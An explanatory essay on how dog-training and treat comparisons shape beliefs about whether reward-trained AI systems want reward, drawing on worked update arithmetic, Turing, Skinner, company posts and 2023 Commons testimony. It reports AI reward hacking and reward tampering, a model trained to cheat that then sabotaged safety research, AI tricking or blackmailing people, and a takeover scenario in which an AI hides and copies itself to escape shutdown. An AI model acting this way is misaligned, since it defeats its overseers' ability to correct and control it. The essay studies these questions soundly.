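# How everyday comparisons for reward shape beliefs about what trained AI systems want

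## What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a program gives the action a numerical score called the reward, and a further calculation adjusts the system's internal settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now use it to train language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

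The vocabulary of reward comes from animal psychology, and people who explain the method to the public tend to add similar comparisons, such as a dog's treat, a video game score or a hit of dopamine. The dog wants the treat and the player wants the points, so the comparison can lead listeners to assume that a trained AI system wants its reward before anyone has asked whether it does, or whether it wants anything. The arithmetic done with the reward during training is simple enough to follow with a pocket calculator.

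A trained system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Given a situation, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and what it does depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers stored inside it. A large language model has billions of weights. An *update* is the change the training program makes to the weights after computing the reward. Reward considered only as a cause of updates, with no claim about what the trained system wants, is called the *training signal*.

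### One update, by hand

Suppose a policy has only two weights, one for action A and one for action B. A standard formula called the softmax turns these weights into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each weight, then divides each result by the sum of the two. Both weights start at 0, so each action starts with a probability of one half.

The policy picks A, and a scoring program returns a reward of 1. The training program then applies its update rule. It multiplies the reward by the learning rate (a fixed number that controls the size of the steps, here 0.5). It adds that product times one minus the chance A had to A's setting, and subtracts that product times the chance the other action had from the other action's setting.

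- Setting for A: 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- Setting for B: 0 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.25

The softmax of the new settings gives A a chance of 1.284 / (1.284 + 0.779), or about 0.62. If the policy picks A again and the reward is again 1, the same rule raises the chance to about 0.71.

In this example, the reward of 1 is used only in the training program's multiplication and is never an input to the policy. It also can't be recovered from the updated settings, because a reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.25 would have produced the same values, 0.25 and −0.25. If the engineers stop training after the first update, the policy will keep picking A about 62 times in 100 for as long as anyone runs it, without anyone computing another reward.

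In most practical versions, the training program subtracts a baseline from the reward before multiplying, which makes the reward even less like a treat. The baseline is often the average of earlier rewards. If that average was 2, the reward of 1 counts as −1, and the update that raised A to 0.62 lowers it to 0.38 instead. If the average was exactly 1, nothing changes. The update depends on how a reward compares with other rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would make no difference once the average had also risen by 100.

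The rule also does not account for actions the policy did not try. A's chance would still have gone up even if B would have earned a reward of 10. In the AIhub interview *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding the field, contrasted a reward learner with a thermostat-like controller. He said the controller drives an error to zero and "is told what to do", while a reward learner has to work that out. Training therefore has to include some variety in the actions, or the policy may never try the better one.

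Suppose A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0. Starting from even chances, the rule raises A's setting by 0.25 when the policy picks A and leaves it unchanged when the policy picks B, an average change of 0.125. That equals the learning rate times 0.25, which is the slope of the policy's average reward with respect to A's setting. Each update is therefore a noisy step towards higher average reward, and over many trials these steps add up. Engineers who say that training "maximises reward" can point to this process in the mathematics.

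*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Sam Ringer, 2022) describes training as a loop. The model acts through a batch of episodes (complete runs at the task), a reward function scores its actions, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make the high-scoring actions more likely in the next batch. Ringer used to think that a computer learns to earn rewards as a dog learns to earn biscuits, but came to believe that training selects rather than incentivises. On this view, training is more like telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest, until there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. This comparison correctly places the reward outside the model being trained, but it is imperfect because gradient descent adjusts a single model, whereas a breeder discards whole animals.

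A commenter on Ringer's post pointed out that a designer can give the model the reward value as an input, though common methods don't. A model that writes software may run some tests and read the results, which can look much like being shown a score. But those results are part of the situation the model responds to, and the reward is a separate number, even when a program computes it from the same tests.

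### Where a language model's rewards come from

A language model learns a great deal before reward plays any part in its training. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text. Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) explains that the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. Developers then steer its behaviour in a second stage, post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. Anthropic (2026) describes the same order in the system card, or technical disclosure, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with pretraining on a mixture of internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the result an assistant.

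In the second stage, the model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token is an action, like choosing A or B, but with many thousands of options. A *grader*, which can be a person, a program or a model, gives the response a numerical score. The update then shifts the weights so that the tokens in a high-scoring response become more likely in similar contexts.

The oldest common way to grade responses is by human preference. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. *RubricHub* (2026) describes this as the main early approach. These people don't need to see most of the responses that the reward model later scores. Anthropic's system card mentions that workers engaged through data-work platforms help improve its models through "preference selection" and other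 tasks.

When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can score it by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against unit tests, small checks that the code must pass. Preference-based reward models apply to almost any task but can be opaque, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), while checkable rewards are reliable but work only for tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

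For essays, medical advice and other open-ended work, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Another language model judges the response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. It also points out that being able to check an answer does not determine what to reward or by how much, which is true of every kind of grader. Developers may want to score style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and someone has to decide how much each counts. Principles can enter training in a similar way. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude states the values the company wants the model to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that the company uses the document directly in training,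 including to rank responses.

So "the reward" for a chatbot may be a network's guess about what a paid worker would have preferred, or the result of a unit test, or a weighted sum of another chatbot's opinions, and one model may train on all of them. None has to be present when a member of the public opens the chatbot and types a question. The weights are by then fixed, and the company can produce the reply without scoring it. (It may keep the conversation and use it for a later round of training, but that is a later round.)

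### Three claims in "the AI maximises reward"

People say "the AI maximises reward" in textbooks, newspapers and arguments about catastrophe, and they do not always mean the same thing by it. At least three claims can hide in the sentence:

1. The training process selects for reward. Updates tend to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.
2. The designers use reward to express their goal. They choose what to score because they want a certain result.
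3. The trained system itself aims at reward. It is *reward-seeking*: it chooses actions because of the reward or high grade they should bring.

The standard mathematics makes it easy to confuse reward as the signal that trains an agent with reward as the goal the agent pursues. Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. De Font Reaulx writes in a set of slides that reward in this model "teaches and is the target". Using one symbol for both roles causes no trouble in solving the equations, but it may seriously mislead someone trying to understand what a particular trained network is doing.

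The uphill steps in the worked example are enough to support the first claim, which is about a tendency. Training can still fall short of the best reward available, for instance by settling on A before sampling B often enough.

The second claim is about how people use reward to specify goals. In the AIhub interview, Sutton called reward the "modern way to formulate the goal". The statistician Ambuj Tewari explains the idea for general readers in Fast Company Middle East's *From training dogs to intelligent machines*. He writes that human designers program goals into their agents, and that the designer of a chess program can score a victory as +1, a defeat as −1 and a draw as 0. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be put in this form, but Tewari says nobody knows whether that is true. A robot that helps around the house is a much harder case than chess.

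Designers can intend a reward to express their goal and still express it badly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this gap with two reward functions, a true one that represents the designer's preferences and a proxy that only approximates it. The model assumes that the agent optimises the proxy, which is reasonable for the model's purposes but is not a finding about trained networks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle towards a goal and rewarded it for getting closer rather than for arriving. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward indefinitely without finishing the task.

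The bicycle is an example of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. *Reward tampering* is interference with the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward, as when a program overwrites its own scoring code so that it always returns the maximum. Many writers call both *reward hacking*. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, traces the resulting confusion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which used one term both for systems that find unintended solutions and for systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. A coding model that writes the expected test answers straight into its program has gamed the specification, but we can't tell from the cheating alone whether it did so out of any interest in reward.

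The third claim does not follow from the other two, as the two-setting policy shows. After a thousand rounds of training, that policy will pick A nearly every time. The process selected for reward, and the designer may well have used the reward to express a wish for A. Yet the trained policy consists only of two numbers and a formula for turning them into probabilities. It contains no prediction of reward and no representation of a grade, so "aims at reward" describes only how the policy was produced.

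A larger system's behaviour can illustrate the same point. Ringer discusses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a simple video game. The researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand side of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right, away from the only thing it had ever been rewarded for reaching. During training, "go to the coin" and "go right" had scored equally well, so the reward provided no basis for favouring one over the other. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system learns a goal that matched the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the field as the study of deployed agents that may pursue goals at odds with the ones the training objective encodes.

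A habit of going right is enough to explain everything the CoinRun agent did. A defender of the third claim could answer that the agent wanted reward all along and expected to find it on the right. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, but nothing in the set-up requires it.

A model could aim at getting more reward even if it never sees the reward. Ringer errs in the other direction by concluding that, because the model never sees the reward, a learned goal will obviously be something else. People work for a posthumous reputation that they will never observe, and a system could likewise aim at a number that nobody ever shows it, provided it had some idea that the number existed. A language model could get that idea from its pretraining text, which includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it. The third claim could therefore be true of some particular system, but it needs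 separate evidence, because the arithmetic of the update does not supply any.

Systems that plan using predicted reward come much closer to it by design. Such a system learns to predict what each action will lead to and how much reward will follow, then picks the action with the highest predicted total. If it predicts 1 for A and 0 for B, it picks A. If B's prediction is then changed to 2, it picks B on the next move, without further training. The decision itself uses predicted reward, whereas the two-setting policy held −0.25 for B without having tried B or having any estimate of its reward. Many game-playing programs work partly in this way. They look ahead through possible moves and use a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given position, to judge the positions those moves lead to.

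The third claim needs some qualification even for a planner. A planner chooses actions based on predicted reward, and its predictions can be wrong and continue to guide its choices after the actual rewards have stopped. If the designers rewarded winning at chess, a system that picks moves by predicted reward is picking them by predicted wins, which is quite different from preferring the +1 reward to the win itself.

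People disagree about how far the third claim holds for large trained networks. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *Physics of RL* studies the question with a toy mathematical model and concludes that training may select either for reasoning about reward or for behaviour that scores well without any such reasoning.

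### Turing's rewards and punishments

The vocabulary of reward and punishment is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory first printed in 1968, Turing discussed the "education" of machines "by means of rewards and punishments" (quoted in Tewari).

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing gave a more exact account. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. Teaching normally involves punishments and rewards, so he defined both for a machine. A punishment-signal should make the events shortly before it unlikely to recur, and a reward-signal should make the events that led up to it more likely to recur. "These definitions do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine," he added. He had taught one such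 child-machine a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Turing's definition of a reward-signal describes the same update as the worked example, in which a reward raises the chance of A from 0.5 to 0.62. Anything that has this effect is a reward by his definition, regardless of what the machine wants. He defined reward by the first of the three claims and expressly declined to assume that the machine feels anything about it. He also gave selection a role, though a different one from Ringer's. The experimenter would try one child-machine after another and keep the better ones, using judgement in place of the natural selection that operates in evolution.

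Turing also thought that rewards could only be part of teaching. He reasoned that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied, so learning is very slow. He proposed adding other channels through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language. The limited information in rewards is also one reason to pretrain a language model on text first, since the model can learn from every word of the text, while a graded response may yield only a single number.

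Turing illustrated the problem with a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by a game of twenty questions, with a blow for every "no", and who ends up "very sore indeed". He used the word "unemotional" for the channels that would spare the pupil this. He had excluded feelings from the definition less than a paragraph earlier, but his comparison reintroduced them.

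## OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT's training to training a dog

In early 2023, conservatives in the United States were accusing ChatGPT of political bias. Guynn (2023), in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, reported that the chatbot had refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" but had praised Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, called the problem "a serious concern". Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*, reported that right-wing commentators saw a liberalism "hard-coded into the system", a phrase that implies somebody wrote the bias in.

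On 16 February, OpenAI replied to complaints about ChatGPT's outputs with a post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It accepted many of the complaints but also wanted to correct "a few misconceptions". It explained that its models learn their behaviour from data and that nobody programs that behaviour explicitly: "the process is more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming".

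In context, OpenAI's comparison to dog training answers the charge that it hard-coded ChatGPT's behaviour. A programmer can write a line that makes a program refuse to write poems about Trump, but a dog owner can only encourage and discourage behaviour, and may end up with a dog that barks at the postman though nobody taught it to. OpenAI made the same point more directly when it wrote that, under its guidelines, reviewers should not favour any political group, and that biases which emerge anyway "are bugs, not features".

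OpenAI called the comparison "not a perfect analogy". It claimed only that training a model is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming, which could be true even if training a model is not much like either.

The "process" that OpenAI's post compares to training a dog includes pretraining, which the post describes in the next sentence. OpenAI's example is a model learning to complete "instead of turning left, she turned ___". This is unlike training a dog because the text already contains the missing word, so no trainer has to wait for a good guess and respond to it. The comparison fits the second stage much better, where reviewers rate possible outputs for a range of example requests and the model generalises from their ratings to requests that no reviewer saw.

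OpenAI did not mention treats or write that ChatGPT wants anything. The word "rewards" occurs once in the post, in the name of a technique. When OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning can fall short of what was intended, it meant its own intent or the user's. It came closest to describing ChatGPT as having a mind when it hoped users would feel that the technology "understands and respects their values". A reader who concludes that ChatGPT works for treats is adding that idea to the comparison, which is easy to do because most people know how dogs are trained.

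### Training a dog, step by step

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how consequences change behaviour, explained the method to dog owners in *How to Teach Animals* in 1951. He told them to start with a hungry dog and a toy "cricket" that makes a clicking noise. The trainer repeatedly clicks and tosses a scrap of food until the dog turns for the food as soon as it hears the click.

The trainer can now teach the dog to do something, such as touch a cupboard handle with its nose. At first the trainer clicks and gives food for any movement. Then the dog has to turn towards the cupboard, then approach it, then bring its nose close to the handle. Skinner thought that even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

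| | Skinner's dog | A language model in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The dog moves around the room. | The model writes a response. |
| Who scores? | The trainer decides on the spot whether a movement earns a click. | A grader gives the response a number. |
| What changes? | The dog's brain, in ways the trainer can't see. | The weights, which a program adjusts by a known formula. |
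| What does the learner perceive? | The click, the trainer and the taste of the food. | The request and its own response, but usually not the score. |
| What did it want beforehand? | Food. | Nothing that the method depends on. |
| What happens when the scoring stops? | The dog eventually gives up the trick. | The weights stay as they are, and so does the behaviour. |

The first two rows match well, and so does the gradual raising of standards. To teach a dog to hold its head high, Skinner suggested picking a horizontal line on the far wall, clicking whenever the head rises above it, and then choosing a higher line. The baseline in reinforcement learning has a similar effect if it is the average of earlier rewards. It rises as the model improves, so a response that once counted as good becomes average.

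Skinner's article also contains a good parallel for OpenAI's point about bugs. A busy mother ignores her child's quiet requests and answers only the loud ones. The child gets louder, the mother gets used to it, and soon she answers only even louder requests. Skinner wrote that she behaves as if somebody had assigned her to teach the child to be annoying. Reviewers who slightly prefer one kind of answer could likewise train a chatbot into a habit that none of them would have asked for.

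The comparison fits less well in the later rows of the table. Skinner's method depends on the dog already wanting something. He advised training just before dinnertime, with pieces of food so small that thirty or forty would hardly dull the dog's appetite, and he expected the dog to repeat its trick only "so long as it remains hungry". A training update doesn't depend on appetite, so the millionth reward enters the same multiplication as the first.

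The dog also tastes the food and can see where it comes from. Skinner warned that early in training it would probably start begging, watching the trainer intently and perhaps jumping up. The trainer has to break this habit by clicking only when the dog has turned away. Begging is plainly reward-seeking, and a real dog takes it up within minutes. The comparison can therefore mislead even though OpenAI left out the treats, because an ordinary dog learns to go after the food as well as to do the trick, while the arithmetic of an update accounts only for learning the trick.

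A dog hears the trainer's click, and the click works only because the trainer has paired it with food. The number used as reward in reinforcement learning needs no such pairing, because it has its effect when a program multiplies by it. The click might still be a better match for reward than food is, since neither a click nor a number has a taste.

The two kinds of training also differ in timing. Skinner found that delaying a reward by even one second destroys much of its effect on an animal. A grader can take an hour to evaluate a chatbot's response without weakening the effect, because the training program records every token and calculates the update from that record.

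The last row of the table needs a qualification, because a model can also lose a rewarded behavior, in something like the way a dog does, while training continues. Skinner advised trainers to "extinguish" one trick before teaching the next, by withholding food until the dog stops doing it. In the worked example with actions A and B, the first update raised the chance of A to 0.62. Suppose A now earns 0, and the program subtracts a baseline of 1, the average reward so far. The 0 counts as −1, and the chance of A falls to 0.53. Once training ends, the program no longer makes these updates, so a chatbot does not become less polite because people have stopped grading its answers.

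### Reinforcers and rewards

Skinner usually avoided the word "reward". He told the dog owners that "reinforcement" was "less likely to be misunderstood", and in *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, an excerpt from his textbook, he defined it strictly: "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". To test whether an event is a reinforcer, an experimenter counts how often an animal does something, arranges for the event to follow that behavior, and counts again. If the animal now does it more often, the event is a reinforcer for that animal in those conditions, whether or not the animal enjoys it.

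People often skip this test and guess based on what works on themselves. Skinner thought such guesses succeed "only when we resemble the organism under study". His caution also applies to reasoning from dogs or people to neural networks.

Turing's reward-signal is a reinforcer in roughly this sense, because it makes the events before it more likely to recur. The number that engineers call reward isn't always a reinforcer. A reward of 1 makes action A more likely when there is no baseline, but less likely when the baseline is 2, so in the second case it doesn't meet Skinner's definition. The number is also an odd sort of stimulus, because an animal senses a stimulus but the policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input.

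Even so, "reinforce" has an advantage over "reward". As Skinner put it in a line reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* (2020), "People are rewarded, but behavior is reinforced." If a company writes that it rewarded ChatGPT, readers may reasonably wonder whether ChatGPT liked what it received, whereas writing that training reinforced a certain kind of answer doesn't imply that anyone received anything.

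Skinner did not always keep to this discipline. In the textbook he dismissed phrases like "sense of achievement" as "explanatory fictions", but he told the dog owners to find "something your subject wants". Some specialists defend the everyday word "reward". Aubrey Daniels International's *Reward or Reinforce?* quotes the psychologist John Staddon, who argued in 1993 that there was no agreement on the process underlying reinforcement, so insisting on the technical term implied more precision than the science had. Staddon added that most behaviour analysts know the misleading associations of "reward" and ignore them. That defence does not extend to newspaper readers, who have not had behaviour analysts' training.

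### Squirrels, children and chocolate

Journalists have often taken such comparisons further than OpenAI did. The Next Web's *Reinforcement learning* (2022) has the subheading "Does AI want a cookie?" and explains rewards with a squirrel that develops its abilities while searching for nuts and a child who may get a chocolate for tidying up. It then describes a self-driving system that receives −1 for hitting a wall and +1 for safely passing another car.

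These comparisons differ from the one with the dog. A squirrel has no trainer. It wants the nuts and uses its skills to get them. The child may know the terms in advance and tidy the room to get the chocolate, which is what it means to be reward-seeking. After these examples, the article says that the algorithm "learns through trial and error to maximize the reward", so readers have good reason to imagine the +1 as a small chocolate. The article never returns to its question about the cookie.

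News reports were still comparing AI training to animal training three years later, when Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award. *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025), an Associated Press report, likened reinforcement learning to the way trainers "mold the behavior of dogs or horses" and described "so-called hedonistic machines" that adapt to positive signals. "Hedonistic" implies that the machines live for pleasure, a much stronger claim than that they adapt to signals. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) also compared the rewards to those that researchers use on animals.

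ACM, which gives the award, was more careful. Its press release defined reward as "a signal provided to an agent related to the quality of its behavior" and noted that the term came from psychology and neuroscience (ACM, 2025). It mentioned animal trainers only as people who have long known that learning from reward works. But the definition still implies that someone gives the signal to the agent, while in the usual training of a language model the signal goes to the program that updates the model.

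### "Grown" models and their characters

Since then, several prominent explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped the comparison to animal training but kept the vocabulary of reward. In a public explainer from October 2024, OpenAI wrote that pretraining "teaches" a model language and that techniques like reinforcement learning "guide" it to follow instructions. By 2026 both companies were describing AI as something that grows.

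In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that "AI is grown more than designed". He described this growth as the result of repeating a simple optimisation step many times with an enormous amount of computing power. Like OpenAI's 2023 comparison to training a dog, the phrase implies that nobody wrote the behaviour in, but growth does not suggest wanting a reward.

The word "grown" also leaves out the person who does the scoring. The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026), whose title means roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", made a similar objection. It argued that the word shifts responsibility away from the developers, when people choose the data and the training objective and can switch the training off. The objection is fair to the word, since the dog comparison at least implies an owner. It is less fair to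 Pachocki's essay, which calls for slowdowns and mandatory safety standards for developers.

Pachocki returned to the language of reward when he described training methods. Developers have a model's actions evaluated, usually by another AI, for consistency with a written specification or constitution, and the actions are "rewarded appropriately". He said directly, without a comparison, that "some agents will be pursuing their own objectives" and may bargain with, trick or blackmail people. He did not say that reward would be among those objectives. He worried that models may fail to apply the values they learned in training to unfamiliar situations.

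OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle what its drafters did not foresee. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim, which its models should not pursue on their own initiative, and that the models should follow a chain of instructions instead. This resembles the position of a civil servant more than that of a dog. But civil servants have wants of their own, and OpenAI acknowledged that a model may give the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations. Dog trainers face the same problem when they can see the trick but not why the dog performs it.

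Anthropic's preferred word is "character", which it uses in two senses. In *character training*, a term the company used for Claude 3, the word means something like temperament, since this post-training aims to give a model certain traits and values. In Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, which also calls AI assistants "grown", a character is a figure in a story.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fuller version of the theory, in which a model has to learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in text, including their goals, to predict that text well. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. We can discuss what the Assistant wants, just as we can discuss what Hamlet wants, without deciding whether the underlying network wants anything.

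This changes the answer in one row of the table. The method still doesn't require the model to want anything beforehand, but a pretrained model may already have many simulated wants. When Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the standard goal of dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments, and the researchers found it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged that goal.

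The theory also predicts a result that the comparison to a dog does not. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also made it worse in unrelated ways, such that it sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude did not express that desire. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. Skinner could have explained part of this, since he trained pigeons to peck a card reading PECK and leave alone one reading DON'T PECK, which shows that a learner can come to do something only on request. But the pigeons' training gives no reason to expect that rewarding a pigeon for pecking the wrong card would turn it against the experimenter.

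Marks and colleagues still use the language of training when they write that developers "reinforce responses" that are helpful and accurate, which is the wording Skinner recommended. But they compare training to what parents and teachers do, and a child, unlike a dog given a biscuit, draws conclusions about what sort of person to be. Readers are therefore likely to attribute more wants to a system described as a "character" than to one compared to a dog. The wants also differ, because a helpful character wants to help and need not want a good grade.

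Researchers have not settled how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. Marks and colleagues describe one view in which the network, like an operating system, has no goals of its own, and every goal belongs to a character it runs. In the opposite view, the network is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. Between these views, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to get some result, such as keeping users engaged, even if no character wants that result. This possibility is closest to the picture of a system shaped around its reward, because the mechanism's goal would probably be easy to predict from what training scored.

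In one experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message from "it came up". The model gave heads, which meant the dice problem, a probability of 88%, and tails 1%. Across 50 variants it consistently favoured the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. So post-training had produced a preference that affected the text even when the Assistant was not speaking. The preference was about which task to do, and the experiment did not test for any interest in being graded.

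Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the theory. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human text from which to draw a character. Pachocki has a related doubt about relying on a well-behaved character from pretraining, because enough further training on very hard objectives can teach a model to bend its good-seeming thoughts to fit the goal. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory's predictions got worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they thought the theory could plausibly become much less useful in future.

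## Testimony to legislators about AI that seizes its own reward

On 25 January 2023, three weeks before OpenAI compared ChatGPT's training to training a dog, two University of Oxford researchers used dogs to explain AI to British MPs. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, were testifying at the first public session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into how to govern AI. The committee's transcript is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Osborne and Cohen had recently written a paper with Marcus Hutter about AI systems that take control of their own reward.

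Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked Osborne what kinds of bias occur in machine learning. He said that biased data was one cause, but that a system could go wrong even with perfect data, because AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". He illustrated this with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that pulled a child out of the Seine and was given a piece of steak. The dog rescued another child and got another piece, and soon it was rescuing one every other day. An investigation found that it was patrolling the banks and pushing children in.

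This is specification gaming, because the Parisians rewarded the dog for rescues when they wanted fewer children in the river. They could have fixed the problem by withholding the steak whenever the dog had pushed the child in. Osborne also gave the dog a motive, saying it pushed the children in "so that it could rescue them and get the steak". A trained system could do the same thing without a motive. If it accidentally knocks a child in, rescues the child and earns a reward, the training update makes all of those actions more likely, including the knock.

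Osborne's moral, that AI will "ruthlessly attack" the goals people set for it, doesn't quite fit the story, because nobody had set the dog the goal of getting steak. An MP could have concluded either that AI pursues a badly stated goal or that it pursues its reward. Butler replied that she was "very worried and nervous about AI for that reason", which would make sense under either interpretation.

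### The treat cupboard and the bear

Later in the session, the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked what risks AI poses to people in everyday life. Cohen answered that superhuman AI, by which he meant AI that does pretty much any task better than people, "could kill everyone". As an analogy, he said that a dog trained with treats learns to do whatever leads to treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself without doing what its owner wants. He added that if someone took a bag of treats into the woods to train a bear, the bear "would probably take the treats by force".

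Cohen's animals illustrate reward tampering. The dog in Paris still needed people to hand over the steak, but a dog with its head in the cupboard can take the treats itself, and its owner can't fix that with a better rule for when to give them. The same training method works on a dog but not on a bear, because the bear can overpower the trainer. Cohen's point was that good behaviour from a weak AI system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave.

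That is a good argument about any creature that already wants the treats. Dogs and bears do, and Skinner's method of dog training depends on it. To explain why an AI would want reward, Cohen said that intervening in its feedback "would actually be what its algorithm tells it to do". This is true of a program that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and picks the plan with the most, but not of a policy like the one with two weights, which picks action A 62 times in 100 without predicting anything.

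Cohen disagreed when Crouch suggested he had implied that nothing could be done, and he limited his claim. He said a system trained to imitate a human would be no more likely to take over the world than the human it imitates. (The transcript has the human imitating the AI, evidently a slip.) He also did not expect systems that only make predictions to take over. He therefore thought "AI" was the wrong concept to regulate, and proposed rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". A regulator could apply such rules by examining the algorithm's design, without having to interpret the finished network.

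The MPs who doubted Cohen mostly doubted that AI could become so powerful. Stephen Metcalfe compared the scenario to the plot of "Terminator" and asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this unrealistic. Aaron Bell said it reminded him of the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had dismissed that fear after looking more closely, but that this one "still seems concerning" after the same scrutiny. He thought there was a small chance that such a system would arrive within five years and some chance that it would take more than sixty.

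The MPs asked whether an AI could seize power, how likely that was and when it might happen, but none of them asked why it would want a treat. Katherine Fletcher came closest. She pointed out that AI doesn't currently worry about where its electricity comes from, but she was asking whether regulators could make it worry, so that it would know it was "beholden to a higher master". Cohen's comparison to a dog gave the MPs little reason to ask about motive, because anyone who has owned a dog knows why it would raid the cupboard.

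### What the newspapers and the committee made of it

The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* quoted Cohen's warning that AI could kill everyone and followed it immediately with his treat cupboard comparison. It left out what he had said about imitation and prediction, so its readers could not tell that he was talking about only some kinds of AI. It also likened the warning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity to make as many paperclips as possible, although that AI wants paperclips rather than reward.

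The Telegraph, as quoted in The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’*, reported that the committee heard advanced AI "could take control of its own programming". Cohen had instead talked about AI intervening in its feedback. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he said that an agent trying to maximise its reward would generally have no reason to rewrite its own code, because the new code might not pursue reward as effectively. The agent might overwrite the memory cell where its reward is stored, but only if it could also stop people from changing the cell back.

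An article from Osborne's Oxford college, *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI at Commons Committee* (Mumby, 2023), combined the two dog stories. It told the story of the Seine and then credited Osborne with the treat cupboard example as well (the college gives Osborne's first name as Maike). In this account, rewarding a dog with steak mostly works, and the danger is that an AI could "fulfil the positive feedback loop itself". Cohen had described that danger, but the dog in the Seine story never took the steak for itself. Computer Weekly opened its report with Osborne's warning about an arms race between technology companies.

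In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The committee told readers not to think of AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It wrote that humans instruct the tool and use its output. A system that decides to seize its own reward, like an animal breaking into a treat cupboard, does not fit that description.

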